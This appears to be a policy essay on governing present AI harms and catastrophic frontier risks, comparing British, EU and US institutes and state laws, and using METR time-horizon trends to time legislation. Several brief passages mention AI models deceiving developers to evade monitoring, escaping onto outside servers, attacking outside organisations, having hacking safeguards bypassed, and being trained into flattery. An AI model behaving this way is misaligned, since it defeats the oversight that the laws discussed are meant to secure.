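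An American critic, writing in Tech Policy Press, recalled proposing that bias be treated as part of every kind of test, because it affects model evaluations, adversarial testing and work on synthetic content. Instead, a working group on society and technology became one on safety and security. If bias does affect all this work, leaving it out may save less staff time than ministers expect, since testers already collect many of the answers they would need to measure it.

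The best argument for a narrow mandate is that some tests need a government. The British founding paper noted that only governments can evaluate certain national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. A university can give a public chatbot a thousand invented job applications and compare how it treats men and women, but it can't easily check whether the model's advice on a pathogen matches classified research. An institute with a small staff may do the most good by running the tests that nobody else can.

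In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) also argued that the government was still addressing bias after dropping it from the institute's work. He pointed to other work in the same department, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects to reduce bias and discrimination. But such a programme is a poor substitute for testing unreleased models. The institute has access to those models, and a problem is usually easier to fix before thousands of employers have built hiring tools on a model.

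This defence also depended on an arrangement that ended in July 2026, when the new government broke up Kyle's department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigns online safety and disinformation to the culture department, but names no new department for the work on bias in AI. That work may have continued elsewhere, but it is no longer in the same department as the institute.

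A shortage of staff was a stronger reason for a narrow remit in early 2024, when the remit was still broad, than it is now, when a team of five working on bias would take up about 5% of the technical staff. Politics may better explain why bias is still excluded. Lutnick's complaints about censorship show how an institute that judges bias or speech can become a political target, and British ministers may have wanted to avoid similar attacks or to keep working with Washington. Kyle announced the change days after Britain and the United States both refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. The timing fits this explanation, but ministers did not give either motive as a reason.

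### The direction of the shift

In Britain, official priorities shifted towards catastrophic risks such as weapons and loss of control, even as public alarm about chatbots and deepfakes grew. If present harms crowded out catastrophic risks inside these institutes, chatbot deaths and deepfake scandals should have had the opposite effect. The shift gives some support to the 2023 complaint that catastrophic risk distracts from present harms, because a minister explicitly ruled out one present harm in order to concentrate on "the most serious risks".

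The evidence for this complaint is limited, though. It holds only if the institute would otherwise have done substantial work on bias, and there is little sign of that on its blog. The American changes followed an election won by opponents of fairness rules, who also removed the word "safety", so concern about extinction is unlikely to have caused them.

Britain's response to the deepfake scandals suggests why they did not dominate the institute's work. Narayan's speech put new social harms first, and in it Narayan took credit for a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent. The institute could advise on such rules, but other parts of government enforce them, so its researchers did not have to spend time investigating complaints or prosecuting offenders.

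Its remit is easier to change for the same reason. Kyle could rule out work on bias in a press release, and a later minister could just as quickly tell the institute to focus on children's chatbots. British law does not require the institute to work on either bias or loss of control.

### Europe, Asia and the international network

The European AI Office cannot drop a subject so easily, because the AI Act requires it to deal with copyright, many chatbots and systemic risk. The office has separate units for AI safety and for regulation and compliance, which should keep routine cases away from its model testers. But if a chatbot investigation took six of the evaluation unit's 36 or so staff, it would reduce the unit's capacity by about a sixth until they finished. Of the institutes discussed here, the office is the one where present harms could most easily crowd out work on catastrophic risks.

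Handling both kinds of case could also help the office, since what it learns about a developer from a chatbot case may be useful in a later inquiry into loss of control. It can demand documents in both, whereas Britain's institute depends more on companies' voluntary cooperation.

Institutes with different mandates have found it easier to work together on methods than on a common list of dangers. They formed an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. By February 2026 the network had also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members met in Seoul that July to work on best practice for evaluations and open questions in measurement.

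The institutes covered both everyday and larger dangers in a joint exercise from July 2025, which tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Singapore's institute led the work on leaks and fraud, while Britain's led on cybersecurity. This division let each institute specialise without leaving the other subjects out. All of them could also learn from the same practical problems, such as how to judge an agent by its steps as well as its final answer.

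## Did laws against present harms prepare the way for frontier rules?

Testing institutes in Britain and the United States depend largely on companies' cooperation. The American laws that bind frontier developers come from California, New York and Illinois, all of which had earlier passed laws on present harms. If those earlier laws prepared the way for the frontier laws, there should be evidence of it, such as borrowed text, shared staff or the same supporters.

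### The groundwork argument

Tokson and colleagues argue that AI can go wrong at every stage, from design and training to the changes people make after release, so regulators need powers at every stage, whichever danger worries legislators most. On this view, the hard part is getting AI onto the political agenda. They add that liability for everyday accidents, such as those involving driverless cars, could encourage careful testing of new AI systems in general.

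The argument combines three independent claims: that legislators will extend old AI laws to new dangers, that tests for present harms will also detect dangerous models, and that people who believe one AI risk is real will more readily believe the next one is.

American legislators mostly passed narrow laws, and Colorado's broad one never took effect, so nobody has seen whether mandatory bias screening would also catch a model with dangerous knowledge of pathogens. The other two claims are easier to check.

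### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI by Senator Scott Wiener. According to California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), it would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, build in a way to shut it down and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier laws, concludes that the bill went much further than the EU AI Act.

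Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, so it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

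In the same message, Newsom pointed to more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" of AI that he had signed in the previous 30 days. GZERO Media reported that two of that season's laws protected performers from deepfakes. These laws helped Newsom to reject SB 1047 without seeming indifferent to AI, which counts against the idea that accepting one AI risk makes the next easier to accept. His complaint about high-risk uses resembles the argument that France, Germany and Italy had made against binding rules for foundation models a year earlier.

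The veto is therefore some evidence of crowding out. But AI companies had lobbied hard against SB 1047, and Newsom might have vetoed it even if the legislature had sent him no deepfake bills.

### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom then asked a group of experts to propose something better. Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the group, which published its final report in June 2025. The group found growing evidence for risks such as "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control", as quoted by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses. The experts recommended that developers report serious incidents and disclose how they manage these risks, and that the state protect employees who raise concerns.

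Wiener wrote these recommendations into SB 53 and left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, release ban and oversight board. A requirement for outside audits was added in July and removed before the final vote, according to CSIS. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and described it as a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*).

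California's chatbot law, SB 243, cannot have prepared the way for its frontier law, SB 53, because Newsom signed SB 53 two weeks earlier. The campaign for SB 243 might have helped by keeping AI in the news, and so might older laws on deepfakes. But the documented origins of SB 53 are a failed frontier bill, SB 1047, and the expert report on frontier models that followed it. Even when he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom credited it with having "magnified the conversation" about AI's dangers.

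### One template in three states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety plan covering ten subjects, including how they decide that a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, how they protect unreleased models from theft, and how they manage the risks of using their models internally. They normally have to send the state a summary of those internal risks every three months. A developer that breaks its plan can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

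Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", but the definition covers very few incidents in which nobody is hurt. The theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, counts only if it results in death or injury. A model that escaped onto another company's servers and hurt nobody would count only if it had deceived its developer to get round monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

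New York's legislators passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, which would have banned companies from releasing unsafe models. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with one nearly identical to SB 53, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Technology lobbyists had argued that state laws should be uniform (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). The legislators lost the ban but won back a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that this department can write detailed rules, whereas California's agency mostly cannot.

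Illinois adopted the same template in July 2026 and added yearly outside audits. The table compares the three laws with SB 1047, using details from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and CSIS.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with plans and audits from 2028 |
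| Training compute | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Financial threshold | $100 million to train the model | $500 million yearly revenue, for the main duties | $500 million yearly revenue, for the main duties | $500 million yearly revenue, for the main duties |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
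| Outside audits | Yes | No | No | Yearly |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No | No |

All three enacted laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident puts lives in imminent danger. New York and Illinois can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million, three times California's maximum.

The template made later laws easier to pass but also limited them. Illinois's legislators could concentrate on audits because they did not have to argue over definitions. But New York might have banned unsafe releases if Hochul had not had California's milder text to offer instead. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, said the negotiations had shown that SB 53 was "merely a first step" and not a ceiling.

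### Where the provisions came from

According to CSIS, the 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The idea of a published safety plan came largely from the industry. Leading companies had promised such plans at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and SB 53's preamble says that major developers had already made them "an industry best practice". On whistleblowing, California's experts drew on cybersecurity, where people can report a danger in good faith even if nobody has broken a law.

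The same people also worked on several of these texts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, worked on both the Code and the California report. CSIS thinks this overlap explains the similarities better than one government copying another does.

Federal drafters copied more directly. Bullock found that parts of the Great American AI Act repeated SB 53 almost word for word. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the federal draft kept California's deadlines of 15 days and 24 hours for reporting incidents, but did not require the damage in a catastrophe to come from a single incident. A thousand similar failures in one weekend might therefore have counted together. The draft also let an incident count even if nobody had been harmed, though it dropped the clause on models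 that deceive their developers.

None of these provisions appears to be based on a law about deepfakes, chatbots or discrimination. The most similar law is another California law, on training data, which SB 53's official summary cites as existing law. It requires developers to post documentation on their websites before they release a generative AI system or a substantial modification of one. SB 53 requires developers to post a transparency report on their websites at almost the same point. Wiener's drafters may have borrowed this requirement from the training data law, but SB 53's supporters credited the expert report and a Stanford transparency index instead.

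Legislators in California and New York did not extend a law on present harms to cover frontier models, although Tokson and colleagues expected them to. SB 53 added new chapters to California's business and labour codes. The AI law that New York amended in 2026 was the RAISE Act, which already covered frontier models. Europe is the clearest case of a law on present harms being expanded to cover frontier models, but that happened while the law was still a bill.

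### Shared staff and supporters

Even if a frontier law's text is new, the people who enforce it may bring experience from other AI laws. This is most likely with state attorneys general, who enforce the frontier laws as well as most consumer law. While SB 53 was before the legislature, California's Department of Justice estimated that the bill would require eight more posts in its Consumer Protection Section, at about $2 million a year, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses. Lawyers there could plausibly move between a chatbot case and a frontier case. But the department said it couldn't absorb the work without more money, so earlier laws hadn't left it with spare staff. Its estimate also included reviewing incident reports, a task the final law gave to another agency.

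That agency is the Office of Emergency Services, which deals with disasters. Illinois will also send reports to its emergency management agency, along with the attorney general (Illinois Senate Democrats). But California's chatbot companies send their figures to the Department of Public Health. If the same model were behind both a rise in crisis referrals and a serious loss of control, an official who noticed would have to get the figures from two departments.

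New York's choice of the Department of Financial Services has more to do with cybersecurity failures, an older present harm. As Davis Wright Tremaine points out, the department has regulated cybersecurity at banks and insurers for almost a decade, so it knows how to handle urgent reports from reluctant companies. That experience laid groundwork for frontier rules, but it predates the AI laws. California and Illinois also let employees of frontier AI companies report their employers through existing hotlines, which come from labour law.

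The stronger link is political. Nearly 50 organisations supported SB 53, including Common Sense Media, the Children's Advocacy Institute and several unions. Padilla, who was then steering the chatbot bill, SB 243, voted for SB 53 in committee and on the Senate floor. These supporters made it harder to dismiss SB 53 as the project of a few people worried about extinction. They could have joined because they had campaigned on other AI laws, but they joined before SB 243 passed, so its passage can't explain their support.

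In Illinois, incidents seem to have mattered more than earlier laws. Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, argued that the dangers were already real. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that he cited "the first AI-inspired mass shooting" and an AI-assisted attack on a water utility. The state Senate's committee on AI and social media heard the bill, so some of the members who questioned OpenAI about catastrophe were probably used to questions about children and phones. New York's sponsors relied more on forecasts. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) justifies the RAISE Act with expert warnings about AI-enabled attacks and loss of control, and doesn't mention chatbots or deepfakes.

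### States that stopped at present harms

If laws on present harms usually led to frontier laws, we would expect frontier laws in many more states by now. Hayden counted 38 states with deepfake laws at the end of 2025, but a year later only three had full frontier laws. Those three restrict deepfakes too, which sounds like a connection until one works out how often it would happen by chance. If we picked three states at random, the probability that all of them had deepfake laws would be:

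(38/50) × (37/49) × (36/48) ≈ 43%

Some states without frontier laws have regulated present harms aggressively. Tennessee protected performers' voices in 2024 and passed one of the harshest chatbot laws in the country in 2026. Engine, which lobbies for startups and has reason to stress the law's severity, says the chatbot law makes it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support or simulate human conversation, and lets courts order companies to shut down or retrain a model. None of the three frontier laws contains a power like this. Legislators could in principle extend it to models that help to make weapons, but they have not done so. Oregon lets people sue chatbot companies, and Washington has laws on companion chatbots, sexual deepfakes and digital likenesses, but neither state has a full frontier law.

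State size may also help explain the pattern, since frontier laws in a few large states can set the rules for the whole market. Illinois legislators estimate that the three frontier states make up about 40% of the American AI market. But Texas, the second most populous state, passed several laws on present harms in 2025 and no full frontier law, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern either.

Michigan could provide a clearer test. Its Senate passed a bill on children and chatbots in April 2026, when the state's frontier bill, which includes outside audits, was still at an early stage. If the chatbot bill becomes law, researchers can see whether the frontier bill then advances or stalls.

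Virginia and Connecticut are weaker examples of work on present harms carrying over to frontier rules. After Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on high-risk AI in 2025, legislators turned to a study of independent organisations that could verify AI systems. The Great American AI Act would have used such organisations to audit frontier developers. Connecticut's legislators failed twice to pass a broad law on high-risk systems before agreeing on the 2026 law that combines chatbot rules with protections for frontier whistleblowers. In both states, work on failed bills about present harms may have helped legislators develop later measures relevant to frontier AI.

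### What moved Washington

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and restricted who could use it. Mythos had reportedly found thousands of flaws across major operating systems. The Trump administration had opposed frontier regulation for more than a year. But Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, now said the administration was considering an order under which models with serious security implications would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe" (CSIS).

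The order that followed was milder. Trump first postponed a similar order because he feared it could make the United States lose its technological lead, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). He signed the final version on 2 June. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that officials will use classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which models the order covers. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to selected partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using the section that sets up this process to create a licensing requirement.

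Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department went much further, using export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a related model (Fortune (2026)). The ban applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone in response. Officials apparently worried that users could bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence, Greenberg Traurig reports. The government relaxed the controls on 30 June, after two weeks of work with the company, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 (Fortune (2026)).

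Bullock calls the episode a de facto licensing regime, improvised from powers not designed for AI and without due process for the company. The government's tools, export controls and the federal testing centre CAISI, did not come from laws on deepfakes or chatbots. Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. CAISI already existed, and after Mythos it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

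A demonstrated capability seems to have changed this administration's position on regulating frontier models, after years of present harms had not. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act against sexual deepfakes in 2025, yet that December Trump was still trying to stop states from regulating frontier models. His officials changed their position within two months of Mythos. Lawyers at Lewis Brisbois (2026) name frontier capabilities as the catalyst, and Trahan wrote that she came to support the federal frontier draft because of Mythos.

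This is surprising because research on focusing events suggests that a laboratory result should move politicians less than a visible victim does. Mythos may have been an exception because engineers can easily check each software flaw, whereas nobody can safely confirm that a model's recipe for a pathogen works. Officials had also worried about hackers for decades, so Mythos worsened a threat they already took seriously.

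But governments had acted on catastrophic risk without such a demonstration. Biden's 2023 order placed requirements on frontier developers until Trump revoked it on his first day back in office (PPC Land (2026)). California and New York enacted their laws before Mythos was known outside Anthropic. The demonstration mattered most to officials who had previously rejected the idea of regulating catastrophic risk, and it only partly persuaded them. The June order selects models by their cyber capabilities, so it could miss a model that has dangerous biological capabilities but is not especially good at hacking.

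## Should present harms and catastrophic risks be governed together or apart?

California passed separate laws on chatbots and frontier models, while the EU regulated uses of AI and general-purpose models in one act. Which approach works better depends partly on whether present harms and catastrophic risks are distinct problems, and several researchers think they are not.

### Is the division real?

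Researchers used to divide the field into "near-term" and "long-term" issues. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that these labels mix up four questions:

- Capabilities: does the problem come from today's AI systems or from much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: will it affect society soon or far into the future?
- Certainty: how well do people understand it?
- Extremity: how much damage could it do?

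Each answer is a matter of degree, and a problem can be "near-term" on one question and "long-term" on another. For instance, biased software that companies already use could entrench inequality for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone also think the labels make people misread each other. For example, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon, though Bostrom's argument did not depend on their arriving soon.

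The distinction between "present harms" and "catastrophic risk" is somewhat weak because the first term is about time and the second is about size. The two can overlap, since a model that is already on sale could cause a catastrophe.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh challenges the division between present harms and catastrophic risks on different grounds. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock destroys it. In the paper's main scenario, years of manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption leave people distrustful and markets fragile. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents, and governments that might once have coped cannot work together to recover.

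One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's economies are much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh agrees that the interactions are complex and argues that governments should build systems to monitor them, but leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. Without knowing those thresholds, a regulator could not tell a society close to collapse from one in temporary difficulty. The scenario also needs a huge cyberattack to set off the collapse, and rules for frontier AI already aim to prevent such attacks.

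Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, suggest that present AI may be an existential risk factor, because rivalry over it could push countries to neglect safety and because it can spread disinformation. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, without being one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer their claim as a hypothesis, and they deliberately leave out ways AI might reduce existential risk.

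If they are right, some laws on present harms would make catastrophe less likely even without leading to a frontier law. This benefit would be separate from the groundwork effect, which concerns how later governance develops, and it would depend on which harm a law addressed. Limits on mass surveillance or disinformation might make a society more resilient, but a rule that chatbots must refer suicidal users to crisis services would hardly affect how well a society copes with a pandemic.

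Legislators can accept all these connections and still need different rules for present harms and catastrophic risks. When hiring software is biased, investigators can compare hundreds of decisions, courts can compensate the applicants, and the employer can fix the program. After an engineered pandemic, compensation would be close to meaningless. The useful distinction for legislators is therefore whether society can tolerate a failure and learn from it. If so, the law can rely partly on complaints and lawsuits. Otherwise, it has to act before anyone is hurt, which means regulating the few companies able to cause the disaster.

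Accumulative harms fit this distinction badly, because people might be able to correct each harm but not their combined effect. Work may be an example. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) argues that the greatest immediate risk may be the loss of workers' agency and economic dignity. Chatbot laws and frontier AI laws do little to address that loss.

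### Which should come first?

One argument for putting present harms first is that their victims are known. The Dutch families whom the tax administration wrongly accused of fraud, for example, can say what they lost and who was responsible. But deaths in a future catastrophe would matter just as much, even though nobody can identify the victims today. This objection is stronger when a government is deciding which harms to prevent than when it is deciding whether to repair harm it has done. A government owes redress to people it has already wronged, which it does not yet owe to possible future victims.

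The evidence for present harms is also firmer. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. That comparison is much less convincing now that models have broken out of test environments and attacked outside organisations. However, remedies for present harms are still easier to test. Researchers can check within a year or two whether chatbots refer more suicidal users to help, but a decade without a catastrophe would be little evidence that safety plans had prevented one.

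The argument from justice is that present harms often fall on people with little power, such as job applicants and benefit claimants, while companies and governments save money. Asking these people to wait because of a speculative danger would add to the unfairness. But a catastrophe would probably also be unfair, since poor people have the least savings and the worst medical care to fall back on.

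The main argument for putting catastrophic risk first is its scale. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen summarise the reasoning: if the loss would be large enough, even a tiny reduction in its probability is worth a great deal. Suppose a law cut the chance of a disaster that would kill 100 million people from 1% to 0.99%. The expected number of lives saved would be:

0.0001 × 100 million = 10,000

Few chatbot laws could save as many. But nobody can measure a change in risk of one hundredth of a percentage point, and the law might instead raise the risk, for instance by driving development to less careful companies. If it were equally likely to raise the risk by the same amount, its expected benefit would be zero. Supporters can fairly answer that ignoring effects nobody can measure means assuming they are zero, which is also a guess.

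The other argument is that a catastrophe may be irreversible. Congress could pass an oil-spill law after the Exxon Valdez, but it could not respond to a disaster that destroyed it. This argument is strong for human extinction or a permanent loss of control. It is much weaker for most events that would meet California's definition of catastrophe, because a country could still change its laws after 51 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

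Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, reject a fixed order of priority. They argue that AI safety should include all work to reduce harm from AI, and that people should judge each project on its merits, whether it concerns bias or bioterrorism. They are writing about the boundaries of a research field, but legislators could apply the same principle by asking what another hearing or inspector would achieve. For example, a state's eleventh deepfake law may add little, as may a second frontier AI law that copies the first.

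### Agreement without shared reasons

Legislators can vote without settling these arguments first. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Such agreements suit urgent problems when the deeper dispute is unlikely to be settled soon. Countries with very different philosophies agreed on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way.

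Stix and Maas support their case with examples from other technologies. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-missile systems kept to a few concrete goals, built links with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited those systems. Nanotechnology researchers had a bitter public quarrel in 2003 that reduced their field to a caricature, and may have lost a chance to shape policy. Stix and Maas selected these cases, which differ in many ways besides how united the researchers were.

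Stix and Maas suggest cooperation on military uses of AI, disinformation, surveillance and the publication of research that others could misuse. Outside audits would be another suitable area for cooperation. One legislator may want them because hiring software could be biased and another because a model could help build a weapon, but both can vote for a law that makes companies admit auditors.

That agreement could break down as soon as the auditors have time for only one of the two tests. Stix and Maas recognise this danger. They warn that an agreement that avoids the underlying dispute may prove brittle when AI changes, and that nobody can say in advance where it will fail. They also call it a stopgap, which might cut short a debate that would have produced a better policy. They worry too that people will agree only on vague principles such as "responsible AI development". They recommend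 tying any agreement to specific measures, so a bill should state who audits what, and how often.

### Three legal designs

A legislature could cover present harms and catastrophic risks in one act or in separate statutes. It could also set the duties for each in separate laws but have them share some systems, such as a single one for incident reports, audits and whistleblowers.

| | One comprehensive act | Separate statutes | Shared machinery, separate duties |
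|---|---|---|---|
| Closest example | EU AI Act | California's SB 243 and SB 53 | None in full |
| Speed | 39 months from proposal to entry into force | SB 53 became law a year after the veto of SB 1047 | Untested |
| Gaps | Fewer, but old categories may fit new systems badly | Likely where a system fits neither law | Fewer in reporting, but still likely in the duties |
| Competition for staff | High if one office does everything | Low, but agencies may not share what they learn | High unless the office has separate teams |
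| Exposure to a backlash | One amending bill can reopen every part | Opponents must attack each law | Cuts to the shared office would weaken both sets of duties |
| Later changes | One law to amend, which took the EU about eight months | Each law needs its own bill | Officials can change common forms and procedures once |

The main drawback of a comprehensive act is that it is slow to pass, though it is fairly quick to amend. Opponents can also attack all of its provisions at once, although in 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems and kept those for general-purpose models. Separate statutes suit a legislature that has a majority for one law but not yet for the other. Their weakness is that neither may cover a new kind of system, as is largely the case with AI agents.

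In 2024, Arnold and Toner described many of the measures that could address both present harms and catastrophic risks. They proposed a public system for tracking AI incidents, with government funding and the power to investigate, similar to the systems used in aviation. They also proposed independent auditors, supervised by a public body like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Governments could start by requiring outside certification for some of the AI systems they buy. Arnold and Toner also called for better methods of measuring AI, because developers' own tests were hard to reproduce or compare.

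Whistleblower protection fits the same design, though it was not on their list. An engineer who notices that training has made a model flatter its users may not know whether this is a consumer problem or an early sign of something worse. If the law protects only reports about catastrophic risk, the engineer has to guess correctly which it is before speaking up.

The machinery could still crowd out catastrophic risks if everyday cases overwhelm it. Imagine an office that can read 40 incident reports a day and receives 50, nearly all about chatbots. After 100 working days it has a backlog of 1,000. If staff read reports in the order they arrive, a new report that a frontier model has escaped would wait:

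1,000 ÷ 40 = 25 working days

The state frontier laws set a 24-hour deadline for reporting the most urgent incidents, which would be pointless if nobody opened the reports for five weeks. The office would need to sort reports on arrival and reserve some staff for the most dangerous incidents. It would also need different experts for different audits, because checking hiring software for bias requires expertise in statistics and discrimination law, while testing whether a model can escape requires expertise in computer security.

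Kasirzadeh proposes a similar design for different reasons. It combines central oversight of advanced AI with a network of bodies that watch for accumulating harm in particular sectors. They would share data, much as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. On present evidence, shared systems with separate duties look like the best compromise, but no government has tried this approach in full, so its drawbacks are less well known than those of the other options.

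### How much AI changes during a delay

The right design also depends on how fast AI improves. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, explains this as the time a human expert needs for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model runs. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) estimated that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and found that those of public models had reached up to 27 hours.

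At that pace, the growth in time horizon during the EU's sixteen-month delay to its hiring and lending duties would be:

2^(16 ÷ 3.6) = 2^4.4 ≈ 22

The table repeats the calculation for slower progress, starting from 27 hours. The middle row uses METR's (2026) average doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, and the last row shows a hypothetical slowdown.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 16 months | Growth | Time horizon at the end |
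|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 4.4 | 22-fold | About 590 hours, or 15 working weeks |
| 196 days | 2.5 | 5.6-fold | About 150 hours, or 4 working weeks |
| 24 months | 0.7 | 1.6-fold | About 43 hours, or 1 working week |

Growth is very sensitive to the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler found that each reanalysis of the data changed the doubling times by less than 10%. Even a 10% error in the 3.6-month figure would change the 22-fold growth to about 16-fold or 31-fold. The time horizons were less certain, and one kind of error could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

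A twenty-fold increase in task length does not make AI twenty times as capable or as dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear goals, and METR warns that models do worse on messier work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on real work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure was growing much more slowly than the extrapolations implied.

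Other evidence points to faster progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures on how well 13 of its models predicted text from the company's own code. The models' prediction error had been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but considers runaway acceleration "far from inevitable" because a shortage of computing power could still limit it. Legislators should therefore plan for several possible rates of AI progress.

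### What to pass first, and how to keep it current

A legislature could pass a modest frontier law now, or pass a chatbot law first and use the experience to write a stronger frontier law two years later. If models' time horizons double every 24 months, they will be twice as long by then, and the wait may be worthwhile. If they double every 3.6 months, they will be about 100 times as long. The groundwork effect is worth much less when progress is fast, because officials need time to gain experience and campaigners need time to find allies.

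If AI progress is fast and legislators have time for only one bill, it should cover basic frontier duties and shared regulatory machinery. Meanwhile, victims of present harms can at least use existing negligence and discrimination law, although it often serves them badly. If progress is slow, it makes more sense to start with present harms and use what investigators learn from them to shape the frontier rules. Legislatures can pursue both laws at once where different committees or sponsors can handle them, as in California in 2025.

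Start dates matter as much as the order of the bills. Most of the proposed SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, enough time for five doublings at the current pace, or 32-fold growth. Companies can report incidents and stop punishing whistleblowers almost immediately, but audits have to wait until there are enough qualified auditors.

Fast progress also makes detailed rules go out of date sooner. Legislators can put general duties in the statute, such as testing models and containing dangerous ones, and let an agency update the tests and thresholds. This gives officials more discretion. Some legislators will resist that, and companies may try to exploit it by lobbying for weaker tests.

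California's update clause, which provides for yearly advice on its definitions, is reasonable but can become too slow if time horizons grow faster. They grow 3.6-fold in a year if they double every 196 days, but tenfold if they double every 3.6 months. At the faster rate, the state would have to review its definitions every six or seven months to keep the growth between reviews at 3.6-fold.

A law could instead require a review whenever time horizons quadruple. Reviews would then come every 7 months at the current pace, every 13 months at the older pace, and every four years if the doubling time rose to 24 months. Companies would face frequent rule changes only when the technology was changing quickly.

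Such a clause should name an office to choose the measure, because any single test can become unreliable. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and by November it was using harder ones. A statute tied to the old tasks would have lacked a reliable measure within months. The clause should also keep existing duties in force until the office replaces them, even if officials miss a review. If the old threshold expired instead, developers would gain by delaying the review.
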